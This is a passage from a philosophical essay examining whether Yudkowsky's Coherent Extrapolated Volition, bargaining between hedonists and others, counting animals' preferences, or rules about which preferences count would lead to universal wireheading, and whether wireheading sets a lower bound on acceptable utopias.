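CEV would also hold back when a person's extrapolated preferences are too unclear, which Yudkowsky measures in two ways. *Spread* is how unpredictable they are. Maria's preferences have a lot of spread, because she might want the wire or her daughter depending on which she experienced first. *Muddle* is how much a person's preferences contradict each other, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. The circular preferences that Häggström worries about are muddled in this sense. If there is too much spread or muddle, CEV should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

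Yudkowsky also rejects simple majority voting. He writes that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. In the example where 60 people slightly prefer universal wireheading and 40 would hate it, the 40 would probably win.

He adds that blocking something should take less agreement than bringing it about, and that the more specific the future CEV steers towards, the more agreement it should need. Universal wireheading is about as specific as a future can be. Predictions about people's distant future selves should also count for less when they recommend an action than when they warn against one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That wouldn't justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably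 justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, CEV would protect people's access to pleasure without pushing anyone to wirehead.

These rules would make the strong form of the convergence thesis very unlikely, but Yudkowsky reconsiders them later in the same essay. He worries that if change requires too much agreement, people could get stuck with the programmers' first attempt, so he wants a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. He reclassifies the rules as features of a "Nice Place to Live", which people might choose for themselves, and would include them in the starting procedure only if they didn't obstruct such a rewrite.

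For a similar reason, he doesn't start by giving each person her own wish, although that would protect people from each other. A collective procedure can decide to let individuals go their own way, but he thinks a purely individual one could never redesign the rules for how individuals interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. The divided world would therefore exist only if people chose it. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent group, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and calls this "a real possibility". A large enough majority in favour of wireheading could presumably do the same.

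However, the procedure may not give an answer. The cancellation argument assumes that some wish must win once conflicting wishes have cancelled out, but Yudkowsky allows that humanity may not want anything coherent, and says that programmers must not force an answer. They may try a few reasonable definitions of "want", for example by extrapolating people further, to see whether one produces agreement. This could favour wireheading if further extrapolation made people more alike in wanting pleasure but left their other aims as varied as before. He limits the risk by allowing only a small search and having a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person, approve or reject the result. Such a judge seems unlikely to approve universal wireheading unless already sympathetic to it, though Yudkowsky also expects that something about any good future would horrify us.

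### Sharing the universe with hedonists

People who disagree can also trade. In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse emphasise trade because they doubt that reflection alone will bring people to the same moral view. People have done little moral reflection so far, and their views may drift apart as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same place in any direction are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Advanced technology will let people reflect much more, with different AI advisers and perhaps redesigned minds, so their views could diverge further.

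MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that we shouldn't expect convergence, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If such facts exist, they may be so strange that people who learn them aren't moved to act on them. Without them, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting to end up in the same place. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in a view close to Sinhababu's, on which good experiences reveal their own goodness. Such experiences could draw very different people towards the same values, but they don't think anyone should be confident in this view.

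Two people who became hedonists would still have to agree on which kinds of brain or computer produce pleasure most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. They might settle on the experiences that most strongly attract the people having them. But MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people also value experiences without this attraction, such as those that take them outside their comfort zone. A committed hedonist could dismiss those preferences as mistakes. The remaining disagreements would still matter, because someone who thinks hedonium should consist of tiny repeated flashes of ecstasy may see almost no value in a galaxy full of long, serene experiences.

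Trade works best when people want different amounts of resources. Suppose most people want something like an ordinary utopia and don't much mind what happens beyond the Milky Way, while a minority of hedonists want as much hedonium as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the hedonists could have all the other galaxies within reach, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same deal to illustrate trade between people with common-sense views and total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. Almost all the matter in that future would be hedonium, but hardly any of the people alive at the time of the deal need have become wireheads.

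Such a deal is harder to make when both sides want as much as possible. Two groups can sometimes share resources by creating something that both value highly, such as beings who are both blissful and wise. But hedonium probably leaves no room for anything else, and someone who wants every galaxy untouched gains nothing from one filled with bliss. Forethought models a situation like this as an auction of space in which most people bid only for nearby galaxies. The rare groups with unlimited aims divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers. If one person in 10,000 wanted hedonium and as many wanted untouched space, each group could expect about half of the distant galaxies.

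The date of the bargain could also matter. Today, most people would be delighted with good health, a nice house and enough money, so they might give up distant galaxies in exchange for little. Once they were rich enough to have these, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, they might care more about things they can never have enough of, including galaxies to own like collector's items. If so, hedonists would do better to bargain early. Nobody knows how many people will have unlimited wishes. A reader's critique, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, calls the central argument of the series "surprisingly robust" but criticises it for excessive speculation about the future, which seems fair here.

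A majority could also forbid the trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to most rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelics, drugs that a minority values highly and that arguably do little harm to society. A majority that found hedonium disgusting might ban it even in galaxies that no one else would ever visit. In that case, voting would produce less pleasure than bargaining.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Nash bargaining would reward her, because it measures each person's gains relative to what they would get without an agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 galaxies, value each one equally, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The product of their gains is largest when they take 50 each. But if Alice can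 make failing to agree as bad for Bob as losing 40 galaxies, the product is largest when she takes 70.

Hedonists would be especially easy to threaten, because anyone who could make hedonium could presumably also make matter that suffers. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if people spent 1% of all resources carrying out the worst possible threats, the value of the future would fall by only two percentage points if suffering and pleasure counted equally. If suffering counted a hundred times as much, the future would be worse than nothing. They aren't sure any legal system could reliably prevent such threats. CEV might avoid the problem by extrapolating people's wishes directly, as long as it gave no extra weight to people who could do more damage if they didn't get their way.

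In the replies to *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, a reader, OscarD, suggests that persuasion could achieve some of what trade would. He thinks the few people who seek moral truth might persuade the rest of humanity over many generations. Moorhouse answers that worse views might spread more easily than better ones, even among people who reason very well. OscarD concedes that simple ideas, possibly including total utilitarianism, may have an advantage over a complicated truth, but he hopes such ideas would be close to the truth.

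Hedonism about well-being has the same advantage, because it is much easier to state and remember than a list of a dozen goods. Since CEV extrapolates people together, hedonism might spread among them partly because it is simple. If people then came to want only pleasure, w would rise towards 1 for everybody, and dividing the world or trading would make no difference, because nobody would want anything else. Yudkowsky allows CEV to exclude some of the ways ideas spread, such as the appeal of trash-talk television. It is much less clear whether CEV should exclude the appeal of a simple philosophy.

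## Does the answer depend on whose preferences are counted?

The totals, bargains and votes described so far involve only living humans, because CEV would extrapolate only their wishes. *CEV*, a forum post that criticises the proposal on utilitarian grounds, asks why animals, the dead, or machines that want only paperclips should be left out. According to the post, anyone who decides whom to include is already inserting her own values. A superintelligence can't make that decision by running CEV, because it has to know whose wishes to extrapolate before it starts.

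### Counting animals

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes extending CEV to every being that can feel, including animals and any conscious computer programs (digital minds). He compares ordinary CEV to a version that extrapolates only the preferences of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the superintelligence. Everyone else would have to hope that the people included would, on reflection, care about them. Most of us would object to that even if it might end well. Animals are in the same position under ordinary CEV, and theirs may be worse, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already inflict immense suffering on farmed animals for the taste of meat. A civilisation that kept neglecting animals and digital minds might spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations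 full of suffering. Moret thinks the superintelligence would almost certainly stop this if the victims' own wishes counted.

Yudkowsky has objected that animals' extrapolated wishes might lead to results we would hate, and that a rule covering only humans is simpler. He also thinks that including animals would unfairly favour the people who already care about them. Moret answers that extrapolating a single person would be simpler still, and that Yudkowsky includes small children, who have no more power over the decision than animals do. Moret's argument about fairness is hard to fault, but he isn't sure that anyone should attempt a version that includes animals in practice, partly because it might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

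Moret says that every sentient being wants, at a minimum, to have good experiences and to be free of bad ones. If most of those counted want little else, the convergence thesis looks much stronger. In the earlier model of a hundred people, a divided world beat universal wireheading by 77 to 30. Suppose we add animals who care only about pleasure, and who each get 1 from universal wireheading and 0.7 from the divided world. Each animal narrows the gap by 0.3, so 157 would reverse the result, and the world has far more animals than that for every hundred people.

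A third option is to wirehead the animals and let the people keep their divided world. Every animal gets 1, and the people still get 77 between them. This option would beat universal wireheading even in a majority vote, because animals that cared only about their own pleasure would be indifferent to what happened to us. A birdwatcher might care a great deal about what happened to the birds, but counting animals with simple wishes mainly strengthens the case for wireheading animals.

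It is also doubtful that their wishes are so simple. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) argues that a mouse in pain can't think "I wish this would stop", but has an implicit preference because the pain still matters to it. That is a sensible way to attribute a wish for relief to the mouse, but it doesn't show that the mouse wants the greatest possible bliss. A dog waiting at the front door seems to want its owner back, and the salt-deprived rats wanted salt they had never enjoyed.

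Extrapolation makes it harder to count animals' preferences. Moret would have the superintelligence build a detailed model of each squirrel's mind and improve the model without changing the squirrel itself. He admits that we have no idea what the improved squirrel would want, but points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes unaided either. However, a person has opinions about which arguments are good and what sort of person she would like to be, and these can guide the improvement. A squirrel has no such opinions, so the programmers would have to choose which improvements to make. If they told the squirrel only where to find nuts, it would presumably go on wanting food, warmth and safety. If they gave it language and a thousand years to think, it might develop new interests, such as history, and we would have no more reason to expect it to choose wireheading than to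 expect a person to. Including animals therefore supports the convergence thesis only if extrapolation changes them very little.

### People who are already on the wire

Some humans might also want nothing but bliss by the time anyone runs CEV. In a forum discussion, one participant used "wirehead" loosely, for anyone who cares only about their own experiences. He argued that if people can become wireheads through a simple error, many must have done so already, and CEV would have to give their preferences the same weight as everyone else's. Another participant replied that there are too few real wireheads, or even addicts, to make much difference, and that they want only to stay as they are. The danger would come from wireheads who wanted to convert everyone else. Pearce also holds that wireheads have no urge to wirehead others. If a tenth of humanity were wireheads, CEV could leave them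 as they are and give the rest something different.

The number of people who prefer wireheading matters more if someone can increase it by force. Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, imagines a future in which most people work for fifteen years, save up, and retire at 30 to be wireheaded, while a few holdouts refuse. If only happiness matters, a government might be obliged to wirehead the holdouts against their will. Kaufman finds this repellent and considers whether we should satisfy people's preferences instead. But a holdout forced onto the wire might then want to stay on it more strongly than she had wanted to avoid it.

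If CEV took people as it found them, a fanatic could rig the result by wireheading most of humanity the night before it ran. The superintelligence would then find overwhelming support for wireheading, just as it would if people had chosen it themselves, but this support would be no evidence for the convergence thesis.

Kaufman's solution is to count only current preferences, so what the holdout would want afterwards is irrelevant. He recognises a problem with this. Suppose he visits a society where pregnant women drink heavily and tell him that the baby doesn't care. An early fetus has no preferences, so his rule gives no reason to protect the child it will become. He ends up undecided, though he thinks happiness comes closer to his intuitions than preferences do.

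### Wishes that are cheap to grant

If someone who objects to wireheading is wireheaded anyway, her preferences end up satisfied because someone changed what she wanted. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that we can always satisfy a preference in two ways, by changing the world to fit the preference or by changing the preference to fit the world. If Ben is starving, we can give him food or try to make him want to die.

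Changing a preference is sometimes better than trying to satisfy it. Zinke's example is a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents should interest her in painting or sport. But if satisfied preferences are all that matter, we should go further. Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she will strongly want it to have died on a Tuesday. Forrester (2024) describes a similar device in *The Desire Machine*, and adds that its users would become lethargic because they would never want to change anything.

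Giving easily satisfied preferences to beings who don't exist yet is even easier, since they have no old preferences to delete. Suppose a human being uses 1,000 units of energy and gets 77% of what she wants, while a digital mind that wants only for two and two to make four uses one unit. The energy for one person would support a thousand perfectly satisfied minds. Moret warns that a superintelligence might create so many easily satisfied minds that their wishes outweighed ours, if its goal were to fulfil the extrapolated wishes of everyone who would exist after its next action.

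Maximising satisfied preferences leads away from wireheading, although it looks like another route to it. In Zinke's sense, a preference is satisfied when the thing preferred is the case, whether or not anyone feels satisfied. A wirehead has to feel wonderful, which requires a working pleasure system and a supply of current. Someone who wanted only to maximise satisfied preferences would have no reason to provide either. Tomasik considers whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees has a preference about the temperature, and gives it so little weight that he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. But enough thermostats could still outweigh the mouse, and nobody would have to feel anything. Easily satisfied preferences lead to pleasure only if we first decide that only felt satisfaction counts, which is already close to hedonism.

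### Restricting which preferences count

Several rules would block some of these results, but a rule is useful here only if we can defend it to someone who hasn't already decided that wireheading is bad. One test is whether the rule would also protect a contented wirehead from people who wanted to take her off the wire.

The best-known case comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. Someone gets you addicted to a drug, so that you wake every morning with a very strong desire for an injection. You have a lifetime's supply, and neither the desire nor the injection feels good or bad. If we add up satisfied desires, he has made your life better, which is hard to believe. We can't solve this by ignoring every desire that people would rather not have, because someone in agony would rather not have her desire for the agony to stop, and that desire should count. Parfit would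 instead count only global preferences, which are about your life, or some part of it, as a whole. Your global preferences would be not to become an addict and, afterwards, to be cured.

This works because the addict regrets the addiction. A wirehead may regret nothing, in which case her global preference is for life without the wire beforehand and for life with it afterwards. Parfit discusses a milder conflict of this sort. If you would be mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, he thinks staying at home gives you the better evening. By that standard, life with the wire would probably be better, since an engineer could make a wirehead feel any degree of gladness.

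A more promising rule is to count the preferences that will exist whatever we choose. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* lists this rule among "preference-affecting views", which favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating satisfied ones. The wishes of the drinker's child count because the child will have them whether or not its mother drinks, but the holdout's wish for the wire doesn't, because she will have it only if somebody forces the wire on her. The rule passes the test because the contented wirehead already wants to stay on the wire.

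It also excludes things most of us would include. Maria would love her daughter only if she had one. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, notes that introducing a friend to a hobby she will come to love seems to benefit her. He also describes a woman who is about to be hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. A bystander who knows this would benefit her by ordering the book, although she doesn't want it yet. We could say that the hypnotist must ignore the desire he is creating, while everyone else should count it. Dietz objects that how well her life went would then depend on who was asking and when. He doubts that treating this as a purely practical rule would avoid the problem, but it seems less serious for CEV, which has to choose an action and doesn't have to measure how well anyone's life has gone.

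Even so, this rule wouldn't stop the fanatic. The superintelligence didn't wirehead his victims, so under the rule their new wishes count. It could exclude desires with the wrong kind of cause, but then someone would have to list the wrong causes, and including the wire but not falling in love would assume what the rule was supposed to show. Consent is a more neutral criterion. If someone had altered a person's mind against her will, whether with a wire or a religion, the superintelligence could extrapolate her preferences from her earlier self. For people who had chosen the wire, it would start from their current preferences.

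The same idea supports a general rule against unwanted modification. The post on replaceable attachments adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man is happily married and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking, and a pill would make him abandon all of it to read about science obsessively. He would be happier, and more of his desires would be satisfied. The post argues that if he prefers not to take the pill, taking it would be worse for him, because the attitudes in its favour will never exist unless he takes it. Zinke suggests avoiding this kind of objection by first removing the person's wish not to be changed. But someone who doesn't want anybody tampering with her mind objects to that first change as much as to the rest. Zinke accepts that removing a wish that also covers its own removal would violate it, though she thinks that satisfying enough other preferences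 might make up for this.

Zinke doesn't want to put everyone in her machine either. She considers a principle on which we satisfy existing preferences first and change them only when we can't satisfy them, as with Ann's singing or a couple who want to honeymoon together but in different places. That exception could be dangerous for CEV, because it might let a superintelligence settle conflicts between people's visions for the world by rewiring everyone, as in the genie example. Zinke also doubts that the value of satisfied preferences can explain why existing ones should come first, and thinks the explanation must involve something like autonomy. She is probably right, but that doesn't make the principle circular, because someone can value autonomy without having a view on wireheading.

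Forrester offers a less neutral solution. He argues that if we judge a change of desires by the old ones, we should never have given up the desires we had as children, and if we judge it by the new ones, we should enter the machine. He would therefore give more weight to satisfying a desire the more its object is worth desiring. A hedonist could accept this and say that nothing is more worth desiring than bliss, so the proposal rules out wireheading only for people who already think other things are better.

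Rules about consent don't apply to new beings, because a mind designed to want only bliss has no earlier wishes to override. Moret proposes counting only the beings who exist at a given time, and including new ones as soon as they exist. The current members would know that any minds they created would have a say, so he expects them not to create large numbers of easily satisfied ones. This rule doesn't presuppose that wireheading is bad, since it would apply equally to large numbers of opera lovers. But it could interfere with trade. If hedonists received the distant galaxies and filled them with blissful minds, those minds would soon outnumber everybody else, and the hedonists could have designed them to want bliss for the whole universe. The majority would be wise to limit the newcomers' influence before agreeing to the deal, but that would mean excluding sentient beings, which is what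 Moret set out to prevent.

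## Is wireheading a lower bound on acceptable utopias?

People would want some assurance that the outcome won't be terrible, whatever rule decides who has a say. In *Book Review*, a review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander suggests that wireheading could provide it. A society that had solved every other problem would know how to wirehead people safely, so anyone who couldn't find anything better to do could live in perfect bliss forever. He calls this "bounding the damage".

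Someone who calls wireheading a lower bound could mean any of three claims. The *ranking claim* is that CEV or a similar procedure would choose something it ranks at least as high as wireheading. The *threshold claim* is that any future worse than universal wireheading is unacceptable. The *component claim* is that every life in a utopia must be at least very pleasant, whatever else it contains.

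### What a ranking guarantees

The ranking claim is easy to prove. If universal wireheading is feasible and the procedure picks the feasible future it ranks highest, it will pick either wireheading or something it ranks at least as high.

This argument doesn't depend on anything about wireheading. It would work equally well for a world where everyone has a toothache, because the top-ranked future ranks at least as high as every other feasible one. If the procedure ranked futures by how many paperclips they contained, the future it chose would have at least as many paperclips as a wireheaded world, and could still be dreadful. Knowing that the chosen future ranks at least as high as wireheading is reassuring only if we already trust the ranking and know that wireheading ranks high in it.

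It also assumes that the ranking is consistent, unlike the majority votes of Ann, Ben and Cara, which went round in a circle.

Even a consistent ranking doesn't guarantee that each person will do at least as well as they would under universal wireheading. Suppose universal wireheading would give ten people a utility of 50 each, while another future would give nine of them 90 and the tenth 10. Adding utilities would favour the other future, by 820 to 500, but the tenth person would be far worse off than if she were wireheading. Alexander's suggestion is better for her because it lets each person choose wireheading if the rest of utopia disappoints them. With that option, she would get 50 and the total would rise to 860.

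The option to wirehead is a safeguard, but it helps only people who would prefer wireheading. The mother who refuses to be cheerful about her son's death may prefer her unhappiness. Babies and animals can't ask to wirehead. A man who uses the option may also leave behind a wife who would have been better off if he had never had it.

A guaranteed option to wirehead could also conflict with other things people want from a utopia. According to Alexander, Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. Alexander asks what should happen if she shouts, while dying, that she regrets her choice. If everyone could always escape into wireheading, nobody could have an adventure with that kind of danger. But if people could give up that right, some would end up far below the floor that wireheading was supposed to provide.

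### Is everything worse than the wire unacceptable?

The best argument for the threshold claim is that nobody should turn down perfect bliss for everyone without a good reason. If the leaders of a civilisation could wirehead everybody but instead offered a future where some people were lonely or in pain, they would owe those people an explanation. They might answer that the pain gives life meaning. Alexander points out that wireheading could supply the feeling of meaning too, since people often describe a drug trip or a mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives. The leaders would have to explain what their future offers beyond that feeling, and why it is worth the pain.

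We may also underestimate what they would be turning down. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade. Dostoevsky's bliss is still one of the closest natural counterparts to wireheading, because it seems to have come from the state of his brain rather than from anything good that had happened to him.

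The threshold is far too high on some theories of value and useless on others. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and have many cultures to choose from, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Someone who judges only by pleasure must rank this below a future in which the same hundred billion people are wireheads. The threshold claim then implies that common-sense utopia is unacceptable, which is a very odd conclusion. For someone who thinks wireheading is worse than extinction, the threshold doesn't even rule out extinction.

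The threshold is more reasonable for someone who thinks wireheading is moderately good. But she must already have a theory of what makes futures good, which she could use to set a threshold directly.

"Universal wireheading" also doesn't specify the size of the population. Suppose ten billion wireheads have 100 units of pleasure each, and the hundred billion people in common-sense utopia have 20 each. Someone who adds up pleasure will prefer common-sense utopia, because its total is two trillion units and the wireheads' total is one trillion. So even a hedonist can't say whether a future passes the test until she knows how many wireheads to compare it with.

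### Must every life be pleasant?

The component claim sets a lower standard but applies it to everyone. The best reason to accept it is that a fairly high level of pleasure rarely interferes with anything else. People can be in good spirits while they prove theorems or raise children, and a society that could make everyone's life pleasant would need a very strong justification for leaving anyone miserable.

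The component claim also immediately rules out a case that the threshold may allow. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone else's joy depends on the torment of one child in a basement. If Omelas is big enough, it contains more pleasure than a small city of wireheads, so it could pass a threshold based on total pleasure. Many people would walk away from Omelas, and Pearce says in a discussion with Joy that negative utilitarians always will.

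A model from Moorhouse and MacAskill partly supports the component claim. In this model, the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only about 0.02. A single failure can therefore ruin an otherwise excellent future, much as severe depression can ruin an otherwise enviable life. If happiness is one of the factors, no joyless future can be very good. However, the model is about happiness in society as a whole, so extending the claim to *every* life requires a further premise about fairness.

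On the same model, pleasure alone is nearly worthless, because every other factor is indispensable too. A wireheaded world might score 1 for happiness but only 0.03 for autonomy and 0.03 for diversity, and the product of those scores is about 0.001.

The bereaved mother is the obvious counterexample to the component claim, because she wants to grieve. The claim can allow for her if it concerns whole lives, since a life can include a terrible year and still be very pleasant overall. Pearce's stricter version, which would abolish all experience below hedonic zero, is harder to reconcile with her wishes. At one point he speaks of phasing out only *involuntary* suffering, which might allow her grief, but he also hopes to make unpleasant states physiologically impossible, which would prevent it.

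Someone might even want his whole life to be hard, perhaps for religious reasons. A right to pleasure would suit him better than a requirement. A forum post called *natural wireheadings formal request* asks whoever builds a friendly superintelligence to keep certain simple pleasures available for ever, among them sex, food, dancing and the relief of emptying one's bowels. The writer would consider any future that deprived him of them a dystopia, but he doesn't insist that anyone else enjoy them. A component claim of this kind, that every adult must be *able* to have a very pleasant life, seems hard to object to. Babies and animals can't take up such an offer, so a utopia should make their lives pleasant.

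### Compared with extinction and with today

The better wireheading is, the more demanding it is to require that a utopia be at least as good. Theories of well-being mostly agree about how to help people now, but in *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that advanced technology will end this agreement. A life optimised for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any meaningful preferences, while a life optimised for satisfying preferences would look completely different.

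The table assumes that every human being and every animal that can feel is safely on the wire.

| Theory | Wireheading compared with human extinction | Wireheading compared with today's world |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Much better | Much better |
| Objective list, where pleasure counts by itself | Somewhat better | Worse for most people, better for the most miserable people and animals |
| Objective list, where pleasure counts only alongside other goods | No better | Worse for most people, perhaps better for those in agony |
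| Desire theory | Depends on whether people would rather die | Worse for people who object |
| Negative utilitarianism | Better | Much better |

The first row is straightforward. A hedonist has no great reason to be attached to the present, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being, in which case the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

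Objective-list theories say that several things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. *No Easy Eutopia* considers a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth, and says that, on such a theory, this future might lose almost everything of value. If pleasure is on the list and counts by itself, a wireheaded world is still better than an empty one. It might even be better than today's world continuing unchanged, because tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year and have little friendship or knowledge to lose. But someone who holds this theory would prefer today's world with the factory farms closed to a wireheaded one.

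On a desire theory, a future is good for people to the extent that they get what they want. Hardly anyone in Inglis's survey wanted everyone to be connected to a pleasure machine, though most people presumably don't want humanity to die out either. If we go by people's preferences before anyone alters them, wireheading is worse than today's world for those who object to it. Whether it is also worse than extinction depends on how many of them would rather die than be wireheaded.

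As a negative utilitarian, Pearce thinks non-existence would have been better than life as evolution made it, with all its suffering. Critics reply that he ought to favour killing everyone painlessly, and he says he has no such plan. Universal wireheading would end suffering without killing anyone. It would also reduce suffering more than human extinction would, since wild animals would go on suffering after we had gone. The disappearance of all life would end suffering too, but Pearce's tie-breaking rule would still favour wireheading.

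Wireheading is therefore better than extinction on most of these theories. That makes it a plausible lower bound if the alternative is extinction, but a future slightly worse than wireheading might still be acceptable.

### Would anyone be left on the wire?

Some opponents of wireheading regard it as a kind of suicide. A permanent wirehead never speaks to her friends again, makes no plans, and changes nothing outside her own head. To her friends, she might as well have died. But suppose she had instead moved somewhere nobody could contact her, and her friends knew she was happy there. They would miss her, but many would also be glad for her. So their loss doesn't show that wireheading has ended her life.

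She might also stop benefiting from the bliss because she no longer exists. If a person survives only as long as enough of her memories, intentions and character do, then decades of undifferentiated bliss might leave nobody we could identify with her, even though her brain would still produce the feeling.

Whether a wirehead survives depends on what the wire does. Someone who comes off it after three months with her memories intact has survived, as people survive dreamless sleep. Alexander imagines a wirehead who walks through the woods at sunrise and feels a blend of joy at her first child's birth, Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity, and St Teresa's ecstasy, then walks somewhere else in the afternoon and feels a different blend. She is obviously alive. Alexander thinks people would object that she is cheating, because her feelings don't fit anything she has done. That may be a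 good objection, but it isn't about whether she survives, and it has less force against her than it would against someone lying in bed on life support.

If the wire does destroy the person, even the comparison with extinction becomes unclear. Moorhouse and MacAskill count humanity as extinct when its population has fallen to zero and no morally valuable successor has replaced it. A hedonist would count the blissful beings on the wire as valuable successors, but someone who saw no value in bliss without a person to enjoy it would say that humanity had died out.

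### Pleasure without happy lives

Another argument accepts that happy lives are good but denies that maximising pleasure would produce more of them. People who hope for as much pleasure as possible often picture a vast number of happy people with friends and plans. This is reasonable today because only living creatures feel pleasure, so anyone who wants more of it has to improve or create lives. With better technology, the most efficient way to produce pleasure might be to have a computer endlessly repeat the second in which a father hears that his daughter is out of danger, without simulating the rest of his life. Relationships might also waste computation, since a thousand people who all know one another need 999,000 mental portraits of each other, while a thousand equally happy people who knew no one would need none.

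A hedonist could reply that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require something like a life, with memories and plans. If so, the most efficient kind of bliss might look more like the lives we know. But a thoroughgoing hedonist would accept the same blissful second repeated over and over if that turned out to be possible. Anyone who finds the reply reassuring would be disappointed, so she evidently cares about something besides pleasure. She could say that pleasure is good only as part of a life, but then she has to explain what the life adds.

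A hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks we ought to maximise pleasure, must admit that wireheading people isn't the best use of their atoms. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a scenario from Bostrom in which hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true. A superintelligence that acted on this truth would kill us to make hedonium, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently.

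Bostrom's proposed compromise would turn everything but the Milky Way into hedonium, the same division that hedonists might reach by trade. By his figures, hedonists would give up about one galaxy in a hundred billion, so they should consider the result almost perfect, and vastly better than a planet of wireheads. So even hedonism doesn't imply that people in an acceptable future must be wireheads or feel as good as them.

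### Averaging over rival theories

Someone who isn't sure which theory is right needs a way to combine the theories' verdicts. Moorhouse and MacAskill begin by using gambles to measure the value of futures. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. On a given theory, a future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. The best feasible future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than having the other future for certain.

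On this scale, a future that scores below 0.5 is worse than that coin toss, even if everyone in it is very happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is counterintuitive. They add that even when a gamble is the better option, it may be wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf.

The method also can't represent every theory. Pearce gives suffering absolute priority, so on his view even a tiny chance of a world full of agony is worse than a guarantee of no suffering, however wonderful the other possible outcome is. The method requires a gamble between bliss and agony that is exactly as good as an empty universe, and on his view there isn't one. We have to leave his theory out of the average or replace it with one that gives suffering a large but finite weight. MacAskill estimates that someone who is uncertain about ethics should give suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight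 as happiness.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the method with three utilitarian theories that they treat as equally likely. Under the first, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources people use well. Common-sense utopia occupies only one solar system, so it scores 0.0001. Under the other two, value has an upper limit, and common-sense utopia comes close enough to it to score 0.8. The average is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 0.533. A 54% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be slightly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

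We can do the same for wireheading. Suppose that hedonism, an objective-list theory and a desire theory are equally credible, and that the wireheads fill every reachable galaxy and produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. The scores below are invented, except for the 0.0001.

| Future | Hedonism | Objective list | Desire theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal wireheading | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
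| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.57 |

The score of −0.2 represents a world in which many people would rather die than be wireheaded. On average, wireheading is as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction. If we use this average of 0.3 as the threshold for an acceptable utopia, common-sense utopia passes comfortably, but it would fall far short if we were certain of hedonism.

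The result depends heavily on the size of the wireheaded population. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if the only wireheads were the people on Earth, their bliss would score almost 0 on hedonism. If the other two scores stayed the same, the average would be about −0.03, slightly worse than extinction.

### Changing the exchange rate

These averages assume that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on every theory. The theories don't require this, because their scores, like people's utilities, have no natural unit. In the table, wireheading ranks above common-sense utopia if hedonism's scores count more than about 1.8 times as much as the others. If instead the desire theory's scores count more than 5.5 times as much as the others, wireheading ranks below extinction.

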